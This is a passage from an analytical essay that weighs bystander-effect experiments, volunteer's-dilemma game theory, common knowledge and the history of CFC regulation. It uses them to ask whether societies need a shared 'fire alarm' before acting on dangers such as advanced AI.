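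The neighbours also saw the same smoke as the student, so their calm adds their judgement but no new observation. Their judgement can still be useful, for instance if one of them knows what the building's air conditioning does when it breaks. But people who judge the same smoke with the same ordinary knowledge will tend to make the same mistakes. If the second neighbour always judged exactly as the first did, only one of them would count, and the 20% would fall to about 8% instead of 3%, which is high enough to make leaving worthwhile again.

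The 30% is also hard to justify. Among students who were alone, 75% reported smoke that did not come from a fire. If the neighbours can't tell harmless smoke from smoke from a fire, they will get up equally often in both cases, so their staying seated is no evidence either way.

Two of Grace's experiences show when it is reasonable to trust other people's calm. Her then-boyfriend woke at about three one morning and asked whether she could smell smoke. She could, but she had already checked the house and found people on Twitter who smelled it too, so it was probably a large fire far away. He went back to bed, which was reasonable because her calm was based on facts he didn't have. On another occasion, she was in a foreign city with colleagues when they heard a very loud bang. They remarked on it, joked about it and changed the subject, while she stayed worried and quietly looked for news on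 her phone. She guesses that the jokes reassured the colleagues who had been more concerned. But the people joking hadn't found anything out, nor had anyone in the smoke room.

### Leaving the job to somebody else

A person may also sit still because somebody else could deal with the problem, even without being embarrassed or reassured. Darley and Latané (1968) tested this in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, using the intercom seizure described earlier. Each student was discussing the problems of college life when a supposed participant, who had mentioned being prone to seizures, began to stammer, choke and beg for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not consult the other supposed listeners, who were also recordings.

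| Other listeners the student believed in | Students | Went for help before the fit ended | Average time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Embarrassment explains these differences poorly, because no other listener could see who went for help and who didn't. Darley and Latané think students worried about making fools of themselves by overreacting, but a student who believed nobody else was listening could worry about that too, and it is not clear why four unseen strangers would make the worry so much worse. They argue that other listeners made it easier to do nothing, because each student would bear less of the guilt and blame.

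Grace is reluctant to accept one theory for the seizure and another for the smoke when the results are so similar, but they look less similar if we compare how often a whole group would have acted. Applied to the percentages in the table, the earlier calculation for three independent students, which Darley and Latané also used, gives an 85% chance that somebody helps with one listener, 86% with two and 84% with five. By the end of the fit, the victim would have been about as likely to get help from a group as from one person, and five listeners did much worse only in the first minute.

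In the smoke experiment, students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but groups of three did so only 38% of the time. So something made three people together less likely to report the smoke than one person alone. In the seizure experiment, leaving the job to others did not make a group less likely to get help than one person. The samples are small, and a stranger's seizure is not much like smoke in one's own room. Still, an obvious difference is that the students in the smoke experiment could see one another. That would matter just as much if they were afraid of looking foolish as if calm faces reassured them.

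Game theory gives another way to estimate how much of the gap comes from leaving the job to others. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, described a game in which everybody benefits if at least one player acts, but acting requires a sacrifice. It is better to wait if someone else will act, and better to act if nobody else will. *Let George Do It* explains that the game has only one equilibrium in which all the players follow the same strategy, with each acting with some probability between zero and one.

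With three players, that probability is easy to work out. Let the benefit be 1, let *k* be the amount a player loses by acting, and let *q* be the probability that any one player waits. A player who acts gets 1 − *k* for certain. A player who waits gets 1 unless both others also wait, so the average payoff from waiting is 1 − *q*². In equilibrium the two payoffs must be equal, or everybody would choose the better option. So *q*² = *k*, and all three players wait with probability *q*³.

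| Cost of reporting, as a share of its benefit | Chance that each person reports | Groups of three in which somebody reports |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 97% |
| 25% | 50% | 88% |
| 50% | 29% | 65% |
| 73% | 15% | 38% |

To match the 38% in the smoke room, reporting would have to cost about 73% of what it was worth. That seems far too high when reporting takes a short walk to find the experimenter and might save your life. With the earlier numbers, a 20% chance of losing 100 makes a report worth 20, and the practical cost of 5 is a quarter of that. Somebody should then report in 88% of groups. Adding a social cost of nearly 10 would bring this down to 38%, as would supposing that calm company lowers the estimated chance of a fire from 20% to about 7%. But then embarrassment or reassurance explains much of the gap, and leaving the job to others explains part of it at most.

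People also don't play the game quite as the equilibrium requires. In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) had people play it once in groups of 3 to about 100. A higher cost reduced volunteering only in the smallest groups, and volunteering did not fall steadily as groups grew. In *The volunteer's dilemma explains the bystander effect*, Campos-Mercade found that people helped at once when alone, but later and less often in a group, as we would expect from the game. However, people who needed help got it sooner and more often in larger groups, apparently because some bystanders were altruistic and others selfish. *Are Victims Truly Worse Off in the Presence of Bystanders?* reports much the same for gifts of money. People gave less often when others could give too, but the recipients were better off.

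The theory can also allow for this. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) shows that larger groups can be more likely to act if the cost of volunteering is low and falls as more people volunteer. Embarrassment may well be such a cost, since two people who stand up together look less foolish than one. But that helps only if two people can arrange to stand up together, and most of the students in the smoke room did not even discuss it.

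### When the danger is real

Grace points out that these experiments are never actually risky, and that people might behave quite differently in groups if they were. We can partly check this against later research, though nearly all of it is about helping other people.

Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations. If 75% of people help when alone, an effect of that size leaves a little over 60% helping in company. In the smoke room, each student in a group of three had only about a 15% chance of reporting the smoke, a drop more than four times as large. The experiment Yudkowsky chose is an extreme case, so we shouldn't assume that company usually has such a strong effect.

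Fischer and colleagues also found a weaker effect in dangerous emergencies than in harmless ones. It was also weaker when the other bystanders were ordinary participants instead of actors told to do nothing, and when they were not strangers. They suggest that danger weakens the effect because people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly.

The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a study in which Peter Fischer and three colleagues staged a scene where a man became violent and a woman needed help. When the man was small and skinny, 50% of participants went to help her if they were alone, but only 6% did if someone else was sitting with them. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%.

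This is hard to explain if people leave the job to others, because the other person was just as available when the attacker was large. The result is less useful for choosing between the evidence view and the permission view, because clear danger leaves less room for both doubt and embarrassment. When a huge man is attacking someone, a companion's calm is unconvincing, and nobody expects to look silly for taking the attack seriously.

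*Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd*, a study of how people at the scene tried to intervene, interprets the meta-analysis as showing that the bystander effect does not hold in violent or dangerous emergencies and can even reverse. Fischer and colleagues were more cautious. They found a weaker effect in dangerous emergencies overall, and no reduction in helping in certain cases. They explain this partly by the physical support other bystanders can give, which helps against an attacker but is of little use against smoke.

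The best evidence on behaviour outside the laboratory comes from street cameras. In *Would I be Helped?* (2020), Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and nearly four intervened. Each additional bystander raised the odds that somebody would intervene by about 10%.

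These figures are reassuring for anyone who gets attacked in a city centre, but they don't show that bystanders were uninhibited. If 16 people act independently, each with the 15% chance of acting estimated from the smoke-room experiment, at least one of them will act about 92% of the time. Inhibition that leaves most groups of three doing nothing would therefore be hard to detect in a crowd of 16 by checking only whether anyone helped. Philpot and colleagues say they did not test whether each person was less likely to help in company. They also counted small acts such as a calming gesture, but the footage had no sound, so they missed anyone who only spoke up.

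The presence of others can still matter when a life is at stake. *Bystanders' willingness to assist using automated external defibrillators during cardiac arrest* (2024) found that it made people less willing to run for help or to fetch a defibrillator, the machine that can restart a heart. It did not reduce their willingness to use the machine, but few were willing to do that anyway. People were also less willing to act if they knew that someone more competent was present. This is consistent with leaving the job to others, although willingness is not the same as behaviour. The seizure experiment had shown no sign that a more competent bystander discouraged people from helping. All five students who believed that the other listener had worked in an emergency ward went for help before the fit ended, but five is too few to outweigh the newer study.

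The most useful finding for the smoke room is that company holds people back less when the danger is plain. This supports Grace's suspicion that the famous experiments exaggerate how far people would fail to act in a serious emergency, and people acted without an alarm. Yudkowsky, however, was talking about signs that people can always argue about, which is when company seems to hold people back most.

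### Doubts that suit the doubter

Defenders of the permission view don't have to accept the students' explanations. People often misreport their motives, and these students gave good reason to distrust their accounts. In the smoke room, almost all of them said they had paid little or no attention to the others. In the seizure experiment, students said they knew others were listening but that it had made no difference to them. Yet those with four other listeners took three times as long to respond as those with none.

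Darley and Latané also gave students a list of 15 thoughts and asked which had crossed their minds during the seizure. Most ticked very few, and the answers did not differ significantly between the conditions. Of 65 students, 26 said they hadn't known exactly what was happening, 20 had suspected a fake and 18 hadn't known what to do. Yet the students who never went for help often had trembling hands and sweating palms, and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané concluded that these students were still undecided, rather than having decided not to help. A student in the smoke room might have been just as undecided, and thought of the air conditioning as an explanation only when somebody asked.

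Distrusting what the students said removes one piece of evidence for reasonable doubt, but it does not show that they were embarrassed. Anyone who defends the students as good reasoners also has to be selective, believing them when they said they had ruled out a fire but not when they said they had ignored their neighbours. A student who ignored the neighbours can't have inferred anything from their calm. The students may have picked up on it without realising, but then they were not weighing evidence in the way the calculation describes.

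A subtler reply is that the doubts were sincere but embarrassment helped to produce them. Grace calls the expectation of being judged for looking afraid "fear shame", which suppresses caution in public. She thinks the students' answers are what we might hear from people who saw ambiguous evidence and, at some level, did not want to seem scared. In the filmed rerun, the people in company do not all look relaxed. One woman explained that she had been looking for some reaction from the others and "kind of needed prodding". On this account, the prospect of embarrassment at leaving lowers a person's estimate of the danger, so a student could honestly report a low estimate. This would also explain the truth gas answer, since somebody who wants a reason to stay seated may accept a bad one.

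This version of the permission view is hard to test by asking people what they believe, because its defenders can explain either answer. They can say that embarrassment kept people who thought a fire was likely from acting, or that it changed the minds of those who thought a fire was unlikely. In Kinateder and Warren's siren experiment, a calm companion did not reliably lower people's ratings of the danger. That is some evidence against both motivated doubt and reasonable doubt, since either should have lowered the ratings.

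A better test would give some students an ordinary excuse to leave the room, such as a form to hand in down the corridor, and keep the neighbours equally calm for all students. If students are judging the danger from their neighbours' calm, the excuse should not change how dangerous they think the smoke is. If they are talking themselves out of an embarrassing fear, those with an excuse should rate the smoke as more dangerous, because they can leave without anyone knowing why.

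Grace is not convinced that fear is the main problem. She expects it would feel similarly hard to walk out on a room of people filling in questionnaires because hundred-dollar bills seemed to be falling past the window, though nobody would think her a coward for that. She suggests, among other explanations, that getting up in company implicitly asks the others to follow, and that it is painful when they don't. If so, it should help to say, "I'm just going outside because I'm an unreasonably cautious person," whereas saying this should make things worse if people mainly dislike looking afraid. Her intuition is that it would help. That would be a problem for fear shame, but less of one for the permission view, because a person whom nobody follows still loses standing. An alarm could prevent that loss too, since someone who leaves when it rings isn't asking anyone to follow.

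## Whether common knowledge adds anything to shared evidence

Yudkowsky writes that an alarm creates common knowledge that there is a fire, which can't strictly be right when most alarms are false. Grace considers what else might be common knowledge when an alarm rings.

### What everyone would have to know

What becomes common knowledge might be the alarm itself. A siren is harder to miss than a wisp of smoke, and people who react to it can't be accused of mistaking steam for smoke. But people who have all heard the siren must still decide how seriously to take it, and those who respond more cautiously can still look fearful.

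An alarm might create common knowledge of only a small chance of fire, such as 1%. In theory, a small risk that everyone openly agrees on could move people more than a larger one that each person sees privately. Someone who privately puts the risk at 5% may stay because their friends might think they are running from a risk of 0.01%. Grace doubts that alarms work this way, because people have no idea how often an alarm is right. She also doubts that smoke is too private a signal. If the others have noticed it, they can tell what you are reacting to, and if they haven't, they have no reason to think you are scared when you quietly get up.

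The smoke-room experiment supports her. Once the smoke was making people cough, nobody could seriously have doubted that the others had noticed it, so the smoke was close to common knowledge. Five of the eight groups stayed anyway, and they still had no common knowledge of what to do about it.

An alarm might make it common knowledge that leaving is not embarrassing, which is what Yudkowsky's argument needs. Grace objects that this doesn't explain how leaving stopped being embarrassing. Alternatively, the alarm might make it common knowledge that leaving is correct. People would then not have to decide how much risk is too much, which is perhaps the decision they most fear being judged for. But people often leave while grumbling that there is no fire. Grace would fear looking silly if an alarm rang in her own house without any smoke and she went outside and called the fire brigade, and she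 would not expect much company.

She also asks how everyone could have come to agree that an alarm means it is time to leave. A likely answer is that this is a convention, like the meaning of a word. Conventions are central to the case for common knowledge that the psychologist Steven Pinker makes in *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows* (2025). "Salt" means salt because each speaker expects the others to take it that way. Pinker describes an experiment in which three-year-olds who learned a made-up word for an object assumed that a stranger would know it too, but did not assume that a stranger would know a new fact about an object. School drills could teach the meaning of a bell in a similar way.

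A convention doesn't remove Grace's main objection, however. Alarms sometimes fail to make leaving acceptable, as in the filmed rerun of the smoke-room experiment. Anyone who knows this can't be sure that the people around them will accept leaving this time, or that the others are sure of it. Common knowledge requires everyone to be sure, to be sure that the others are sure, and so on, so these failures prevent it even when everybody would have been happy to leave.

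### Common knowledge with some doubt allowed

Strictly speaking, Grace is right, but economists have a looser standard called common *p*-belief, which Monderer and Samet (1989) set out in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*. Something is common *p*-belief when everyone thinks it at least *p* likely, everyone thinks it at least *p* likely that everyone thinks so, and so on without end. Here *p* is a level of confidence, whereas in the rule for leaving it is the chance of a fire. Morris (1999), in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, credits Monderer and Samet with showing that common *p*-belief is the natural standard for asking whether an equilibrium survives when players lack common knowledge of the payoffs.

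Small doubts don't add up when an event is hard to miss, so 90% confidence doesn't become 81% at the next level and soon dwindle to nothing. An event is *p*-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone thinks it at least *p* likely that it has happened. A claim is common *p*-belief when a *p*-evident event has occurred that always leads everyone to think the claim at least *p* likely.

Suppose everybody in an office hears a siren. Anyone who hears it is 95% sure that all the others hear it, and 90% sure that the others will accept someone leaving. So each person is at least 90% sure that everyone hears the siren, and therefore at least 90% sure that everyone is 90% sure that the others will accept someone leaving. The same reasoning applies at every higher level, with confidence staying at 90% or more.

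People seem to have some intuitive grasp of common knowledge. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) asked participants about characters who had, for instance, watched a car crash in each other's presence. On average, participants were 88% certain that a character knew about the event, and 73% certain of a belief with six layers of knowledge about knowledge. When asked whether beliefs of any depth would be justified, 63% said yes for public events, compared with 23% when one character had learned of the event without the other's knowledge.

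So an alarm that fails to make leaving acceptable one time in ten can still do nearly all that Yudkowsky wanted. How reliable it has to be depends on how dangerous the situation looks. Suppose, using the earlier invented numbers, that staying in a fire brings a loss of 100, while leaving brings an inconvenience of 5 and, only if the others disapprove, an embarrassment of 20.

| Chance of a fire | How likely the others must be to accept leaving |
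|---|---|
| 5% or less | Leaving is not worthwhile even if they certainly will |
| 10% | More than 75% |
| 15% | More than 50% |
| 20% | More than 25% |
| More than 25% | It doesn't matter |

Permission matters only when the chance of a fire is between 5% and 25%, and within that range, the more evidence of fire a person has, the less reassurance they need. This fits Grace's view that even partial help is useful. If Bob seems even a little more likely to think that you have seen something worrying, running away from it is already less embarrassing.

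Morris adds a result that favours public signals. Two people might each be confident that something is true, that the other thinks so, that the other thinks they think so, and so on, taking each statement separately. This is weaker than common *p*-belief, because a person can be 90% sure of each of two things but less than 90% sure of both together. Morris shows that two people can almost always be 99% confident of every statement in the chain without the event being common belief even at 51%. So private conversations could, in principle, leave two people very well informed about each other's beliefs without creating the common belief that a siren would.

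That gap nearly disappears when the confidence required is below one half. If the chain of separate beliefs holds 90% of the time, Morris's formula guarantees common belief at the 25% level at least 85% of the time. A person needs 25% confidence in the table when the chance of a fire is 20%. So a siren can add the most when the evidence of danger is weak.

### The same message in private and in public

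Experiments can test whether publicity changes behaviour by keeping the message the same and changing who else hears it, or who hears the reply. Solomon Asch changed who heard the reply in his line-matching task in the 1950s. People who answered aloud after hearing a unanimous majority give a wrong answer agreed with it about 37% of the time. When people wrote down their answers in private instead, the figure fell to 12.5%. The evidence was the same, but errors fell by about two thirds, a far larger drop than Deutsch and Gerard's partitions produced.

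The sociologists Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader repeated Asch's public version in 2023 with 210 participants and found an error rate of 33%. Paying people for correct answers reduced it to 25%. The basic effect holds up well, but they did not repeat the private version, so the two-thirds estimate still depends on Asch's results.

Asch's result is good evidence that fear of embarrassment can change what people do. It probably overstates the effect for smoke, because Asch's subjects could see for themselves which lines matched and had little to learn from the others. It is also odd support for the permission view of alarms, because Asch freed people from embarrassment by hiding their answers, which gave the group no new common knowledge, whereas an alarm is supposed to free them by making something more public.

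Eric Arias, a political scientist, tested the effect of publicity more directly in 2013, in San Bartolomé Quialana, a village of about 2,500 people in southern Mexico. Working with UNESCO, the United Nations cultural agency, he used a 57-minute audio soap opera in which a loving husband gradually turns violent. Steep ground kept the loudspeaker on top of the town hall from reaching some houses. In that area, staff gave randomly chosen households the drama on a CD to play at home and hinted that nobody else had one. Where the loudspeaker could be heard, Arias broadcast the drama and invited randomly chosen households to listen to it together in a cafeteria. He then surveyed 340 people across both areas.

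| Outcome | People invited to the cafeteria, compared with those given the CD |
|---|---|
| Belief that the community sees violence against women as a serious problem | 0.65 standard deviations higher |
| Own willingness to say that such violence happens in the village | About 0.35 standard deviations higher |
| Would step in or call the police if a neighbour beat his wife | 20 percentage points more likely |
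| Signed a petition for a support group | 20 percentage points more likely |
| Expectation that the next generation of men will be less violent | 0.42 to 0.48 standard deviations lower |

The CD had no detectable effect compared with hearing nothing, even though it too told listeners that the citizens of Quialana believe beating women is wrong. Apparently listeners also needed to know that their neighbours had heard it. Paluck's yearlong experiment in Rwanda fits this, though it did not compare private with public listening. In it, a radio soap opera about prejudice changed listeners' behaviour and their ideas of what was normal, but had little effect on their personal beliefs.

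In the Mexican study, Arias could not assign people at random to one side of the hill or the other, and only about a quarter of the invited households came to the cafeteria. People who had heard the drama in public could discuss it afterwards. A message from the town hall is also better evidence of what the village thinks than a CD from a stranger. So the broadcast may have worked partly because people learned from it what their neighbours thought, which they could also have learned through separate conversations. Still, it changed people's beliefs about their neighbours more than their own opinions of the problem, as the permission view predicts.

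### When acting pays only if others act

Pinker says that common knowledge mainly changes people's ability to coordinate, meaning to make choices that benefit them only if others make matching ones. One of his examples is advertising during the Super Bowl, when viewers know that millions of others are watching. The political scientist Michael Chwe found that companies selling things people use in front of others, such as beer and shoes, were willing to pay more per viewer for advertising than companies selling things like batteries.

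Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Pinker tested the claim in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014). According to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*, they ran four experiments with 1,033 people. Participants could work alone for a guaranteed profit or try to work with a partner for a larger one, which they would get only if the partner chose the same. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* describes a version in which a baker and a butcher could make hot dogs together if the day's price was high enough. A messenger told some bakers the price but did not tell the butcher. Other bakers learned that the butcher also knew the price but was unaware that they knew it. A third group had one more layer of knowledge, and the rest heard the price over a public loudspeaker.

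In the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015), Thomas says that about 15% of people tried to work together when they had private knowledge, 50% when they had shared knowledge and 85% when the loudspeaker was used. The rise from 50% to 85% is the clearest evidence that common knowledge adds something to shared evidence, because the butcher and the baker knew the price in both cases and only what they knew about each other's knowledge changed.

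However, it supports Yudkowsky's use of common knowledge more than his account of people's psychology. A baker who makes hot dog buns risks losing money if the partner doesn't turn up, but doesn't risk looking cowardly. The loudspeaker helps by making it more likely that the partner will turn up. Publicity here is evidence of the partner's plans rather than of a danger.

People also manage with much less than common knowledge. Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020), in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, had 802 people play a game in which two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart. Each knows only their own arrival time. They do best if they both go to the canteen, but they may go there only before 9:00. They are heavily penalized if one goes to the canteen and the other to the office.

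Someone who arrives at 8:50 has a problem, because the colleague may arrive at 9:00 and have to go to the office. Someone who arrives at 8:40 knows that both of them are in time, but the colleague may arrive at 8:50 and have that problem. The same worry applies at 8:30 and at every earlier arrival time, so the only completely safe plan is for both always to go to the office. That plan would have left players with $9.80 of their original $10.

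Hardly any players recognised this. About 90% of those who arrived at 8:40 went to the canteen, as did about half of those who arrived at 8:50. The 680 players recruited online kept an average of $2.36. When participants were asked afterwards what time they could have agreed on as safe, fewer than 4% correctly answered that there was none. 89% said that someone arriving at 8:10 would have common knowledge that both were in time, although some may have meant the phrase in its everyday sense.

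This game models Grace's objection. Her logic is right that a small doubt at the edge should spread to every level and stop people from acting, but that may not matter, because people act anyway. This helps explain how an imperfect alarm could work. It is also a problem for Yudkowsky, because people who treat one or two layers of shared knowledge as enough may not need an alarm before they act. The bakers were more careful than the canteen players, perhaps because the messenger had told them exactly what the butcher didn't know, while the canteen players had to work it out.

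### When one volunteer is enough

Making a danger public can also discourage people from acting. Thomas, De Freitas, DeScioli and Pinker studied this in *Recursive mentalizing and common knowledge in the bystander effect* (2016). *The Bystander Effect is about more than the diffusion of responsibility* (Jarrett, 2016) describes the study, in which more than 2,000 people, in groups of two or five, imagined running market stalls that earned $1 a day. Sometimes the manager needed help from one merchant, who would lose half a day's earnings for helping. If nobody helped, every merchant lost the full dollar.

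This is the volunteer's dilemma again. A merchant who believes that nobody else knows about the problem should always help, since 50 cents is better than nothing. When everyone knows, each merchant in equilibrium helps with a probability of 50% in a group of two and 16% in a group of five. At least one merchant helps in 75% of pairs but only 58% of groups of five. So a loudspeaker should make each person less likely to help than a private message would.

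In an extract from his book published by Behavioral Scientist, Pinker reports that people volunteered less when the message came over the loudspeaker, which made it common knowledge, than when they received it privately. They also volunteered less in groups of five than in pairs when the loudspeaker was used, but group size made little or no difference when the messages were private.

But publicity sometimes increased helping. People were more willing to help after hearing the loudspeaker than when they knew that another merchant knew about the problem but believed that this merchant did not know they knew. They volunteered least in the second case, where they could leave the job to someone who had reason to think that nobody else would do it.

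### Leaving, reporting and warning about AI

Together the two sets of experiments suggest that publicity encourages action when people need others to join them, and can discourage it when one person can do the job for everybody. Leaving a building is an unusual case, because a person is just as safe walking out alone as in a crowd. Others matter only because leaving alone is embarrassing. With the invented numbers and a 20% chance of fire, everyone would do what they expected the others to do, so a siren that made people expect others to leave could empty the room. This is the best case for the permission view, although it applies only when the danger is great enough to make people leave with others but not great enough to make them leave alone.

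Reporting smoke is closer to the merchants' problem, since one report is enough. A siren might discourage reporting, because anyone who hears it can assume that somebody has already called the fire brigade. Latané and Darley measured reporting, and Yudkowsky used their evidence about who volunteers to report a danger to explain why people leave together when an alarm rings. Embarrassment can hold people back from both, but making the danger public could encourage them to leave and discourage them from reporting it.

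Voicing worry about AI can be like volunteering for a task that one person can do for everyone, or like leaving a building during a fire alarm, depending on what the speaker hopes to achieve. One respected volunteer may be enough to draw attention to a danger that others have overlooked. Grace thinks Stephen Hawking calling AI a problem was more like a fire alarm than AlphaGo was, because someone else had taken responsibility for judging the danger. Adding one's name to a worry that many people already share is more like leaving a building, since it becomes less embarrassing as more people do it. Technical research on AI safety is also partly a volunteer's job, because a method that one group discovers can protect everyone. Greater publicity might lead some researchers to leave that work to others.

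Calling for AI companies to slow down is most like a coordination problem. A company that stops alone may lose its lead without making anyone much safer, so it has good reason to want to know what its rivals will do, and whether they know that it would stop if they did. This is true even if nobody is afraid of looking foolish.

A 50% chance of AGI might feel very different in Yudkowsky's thought experiment partly because everyone on Earth agrees on what to do about it. A plan that the whole world follows is much more likely to work than one person's efforts, so even someone who had never felt embarrassed would have more reason to act.

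## Whether societies wait for a common signal before acting on a danger

Grace doubts that people facing a danger usually wait for everyone to agree that it is time to act. She finds it hard to think of any event that made caution respectable to everybody at once, yet people have taken precautions against many dangers. This objection would matter even if Yudkowsky were right about how alarms work.

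### Concern that grows by steps

Grace's model starts with a conversation in which somebody asks, sounding merely curious, whether anyone else can smell something. Another person sniffs and wonders if it is smoke. A third gets up to look, and a fourth mentions the dry grass in the next room. Everyone hears how worried the others are and adjusts their own level of worry, and those who are still worried find out more, until the group settles on concern or calm. People who don't want to seem frightened play down their worry, so concern builds more slowly than it should, but Grace thinks it still builds.

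She compares this to a society that believes the world is flat. Evidence, discussion and a few people willing to look odd could change most minds there. An event that made the truth so plain that nobody could be embarrassed to believe it would be convenient but not necessary.

The first person to leave a smoky room risks embarrassment if there is no fire. Each person who leaves gives those still inside a little evidence, because they may now think a fire more likely, and a little permission, because they have less reason to be embarrassed about leaving.

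The rule for leaving shows how this could empty a room. Suppose five people each put the chance of a fire at 20%. With the earlier invented numbers, leaving has a benefit of 20 and a practical downside of 5, so each person will leave if their embarrassment is below 15. Their embarrassment starts at 10, 18, 21, 24 and 27, and each departure lowers it by 4 for everyone still inside. The first person leaves at once. That lowers the second person's embarrassment to 14, so they leave too, and the other three follow in turn. All five leave without an alarm and without changing their estimates of the chance of a fire.

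But if the first person's embarrassment is 16 instead of 10, nobody leaves, even though the average has risen only from 20 to 21.2. Gradual escalation can therefore depend heavily on one unusually bold person. If a siren lowered everyone's embarrassment by 13, everyone in both rooms would leave.

Grace admits that the usual process "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge" and is biased towards nonchalance. Yudkowsky wants people to act now, but Grace wants them to keep following the evidence, correct their own judgement for the bias, and make it easier for others to voice concern.

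### Fear as a badge

If people were generally ashamed of looking afraid, we would expect them to keep quiet about dangers, especially when the evidence was thin. Grace points out that many people instead announce fears that have little support and that plenty of others mock. When she asked on Twitter, a sizable minority said they were more often afraid of being judged for taking too few precautions than for taking too many. A poll of whoever happened to see her tweet can't show how common this is, but it suggests that people feel pressure in both directions.

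Grace explains this by saying that people care mostly about criticism from their own community, and that concerns often become signs of membership. If worrying about too many frogs is a recognised cause of the yellow party, friends praise a yellow supporter who panics about frogs, and only the greens mock them. Embarrassment then discourages half the population from expressing the fear but pushes the other half to express it. Grace thinks this has happened with climate change and, to her surprise, with Covid-19.

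Grace suspects that sides are often a later stage of the same process. After some people leave a building and others stay, each group may grow fond of its own members and resent the other. Sides make it easier to join the worried group early on, because even one companion can make a big difference to somebody who would not have left alone. But she thinks they may also make it harder to get everyone to join eventually.

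A defender of the permission view can accept most of this. They could say that yellow supporters speak freely about frogs because they know other yellows approve, so their permission comes from a smaller group. But if a faction can give permission, people don't need an event that convinces the whole world. People can also face disapproval for being too calm, and in the rule for leaving, that disapproval would be a reason to go.

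### Ozone, from a hypothesis to a treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) gives a long chronology of what followed. The table adds dates from NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, EBSCO's *Chlorofluorocarbons Are Banned in the United States* and Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997).

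| Date | What happened | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish their hypothesis, then call at a press conference for a ban on CFC sprays | Evidence and public signal |
| June 1975 | A US government task force leaves the decision on regulation until the National Academy of Sciences reports | Delay |
| June 1975 | Oregon becomes the first state to ban CFC sprays | Action |
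| 1975 | Johnson Wax, a large consumer-products company, says it will stop using CFCs in sprays, and others follow | Public signal and action |
| July 1975 | The Consumer Product Safety Commission turns down a call for regulation, citing insufficient evidence | Refusal |
| September 1976 | The Academy supports the hypothesis but advises the government to postpone regulation | Evidence |
| October 1976 | Two federal agencies propose phasing out CFC sprays | Action |
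| March 1978 | The United States bans non-essential CFC sprays | Action |
| 1982–83 | Academy reports cut the predicted ozone loss to 2–4%, from an earlier 10–15% | Weaker evidence |
| March 1985 | Countries agree the Vienna Convention, which promises research and cooperation but no cuts | Action |
| May 1985 | British scientists report large ozone losses over Antarctica every spring | Evidence and public signal |
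| September 1986 | DuPont, the largest CFC producer, backs international limits | Action |
| September 1987 | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol, which requires cuts in CFC production | Action |

Grace considers the 1976 Academy report the closest thing to a fire alarm in this story, and compares it to a person who smells smoke, finds a fire and comes back to tell friends. The dates partly support her. The two agencies proposed their phase-out a month after the report, even though the Academy had advised waiting, so they seem to have responded more to its evidence than to its authority. But Oregon and Johnson Wax had acted more than a year earlier, when federal regulators still thought the evidence was too weak. The policy scholar Roger Pielke writes in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* that Congress had started hearings before the end of 1974.

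Molina and Rowland faced a strong social backlash for going first. As Andersen and colleagues recount, few scientists supported the two chemists publicly, CFC makers bought full-page newspaper advertisements questioning the science, and a trade magazine suggested that they were Soviet agents. Their concern was openly controversial, yet almost every American spray manufacturer had already switched away from CFCs by the time of the 1978 ban.

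People switched away from CFC sprays so early partly because it was cheap. Alternatives for cosmetic and household sprays cost so much less than CFCs that Mexico's industry switched too. Refrigeration was much harder to change, and the companies involved resisted for another decade.

After 1978 the process slowed. The Academy's estimates fell, the Reagan administration had little interest in wider regulation, and DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes. The evidence view predicts less action when the danger looks smaller, although the change of government would also have slowed it. Maxwell and Briscoe report that by the mid-1980s growth in other uses had more than offset the decline in spray can use.

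Scientists then discovered the ozone hole. They had expected a slow decline over many years and had not predicted such a large, sudden loss. The hole was new evidence that the ozone layer could change quickly, but it did not settle whether CFCs were responsible. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, says proof that they were came in March 1988, six months after governments signed the treaty. Maxwell and Briscoe call the hole a political trigger, "even if it was not a scientific one", because a frightening picture of a hole drew attention that a declining trend could not.

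The ozone hole's effect on governments is the best evidence in the ozone case for something like an alarm. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* credits the hole with spurring governments on. But the hole alone was not enough to attract attention, and people had to turn the measurements into a public signal. Antarctic stations had recorded low ozone since 1981, and policymakers did not notice when Japanese scientists published the first report in 1984. Joseph Farman, who led the British team, organised news conferences and confidently blamed CFCs.

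EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* notes that the Vienna meeting had already authorised talks on a binding agreement two months before the British paper on the hole appeared. The public was never united behind the treaty. Pielke cites an American poll from December 1987 and January 1988 in which ozone came fourteenth out of 28 environmental problems, with fewer than half of respondents seriously concerned. The poll rules out common knowledge among the public that ozone was an emergency, though negotiators and chemical companies may have shared a stronger sense that it was.

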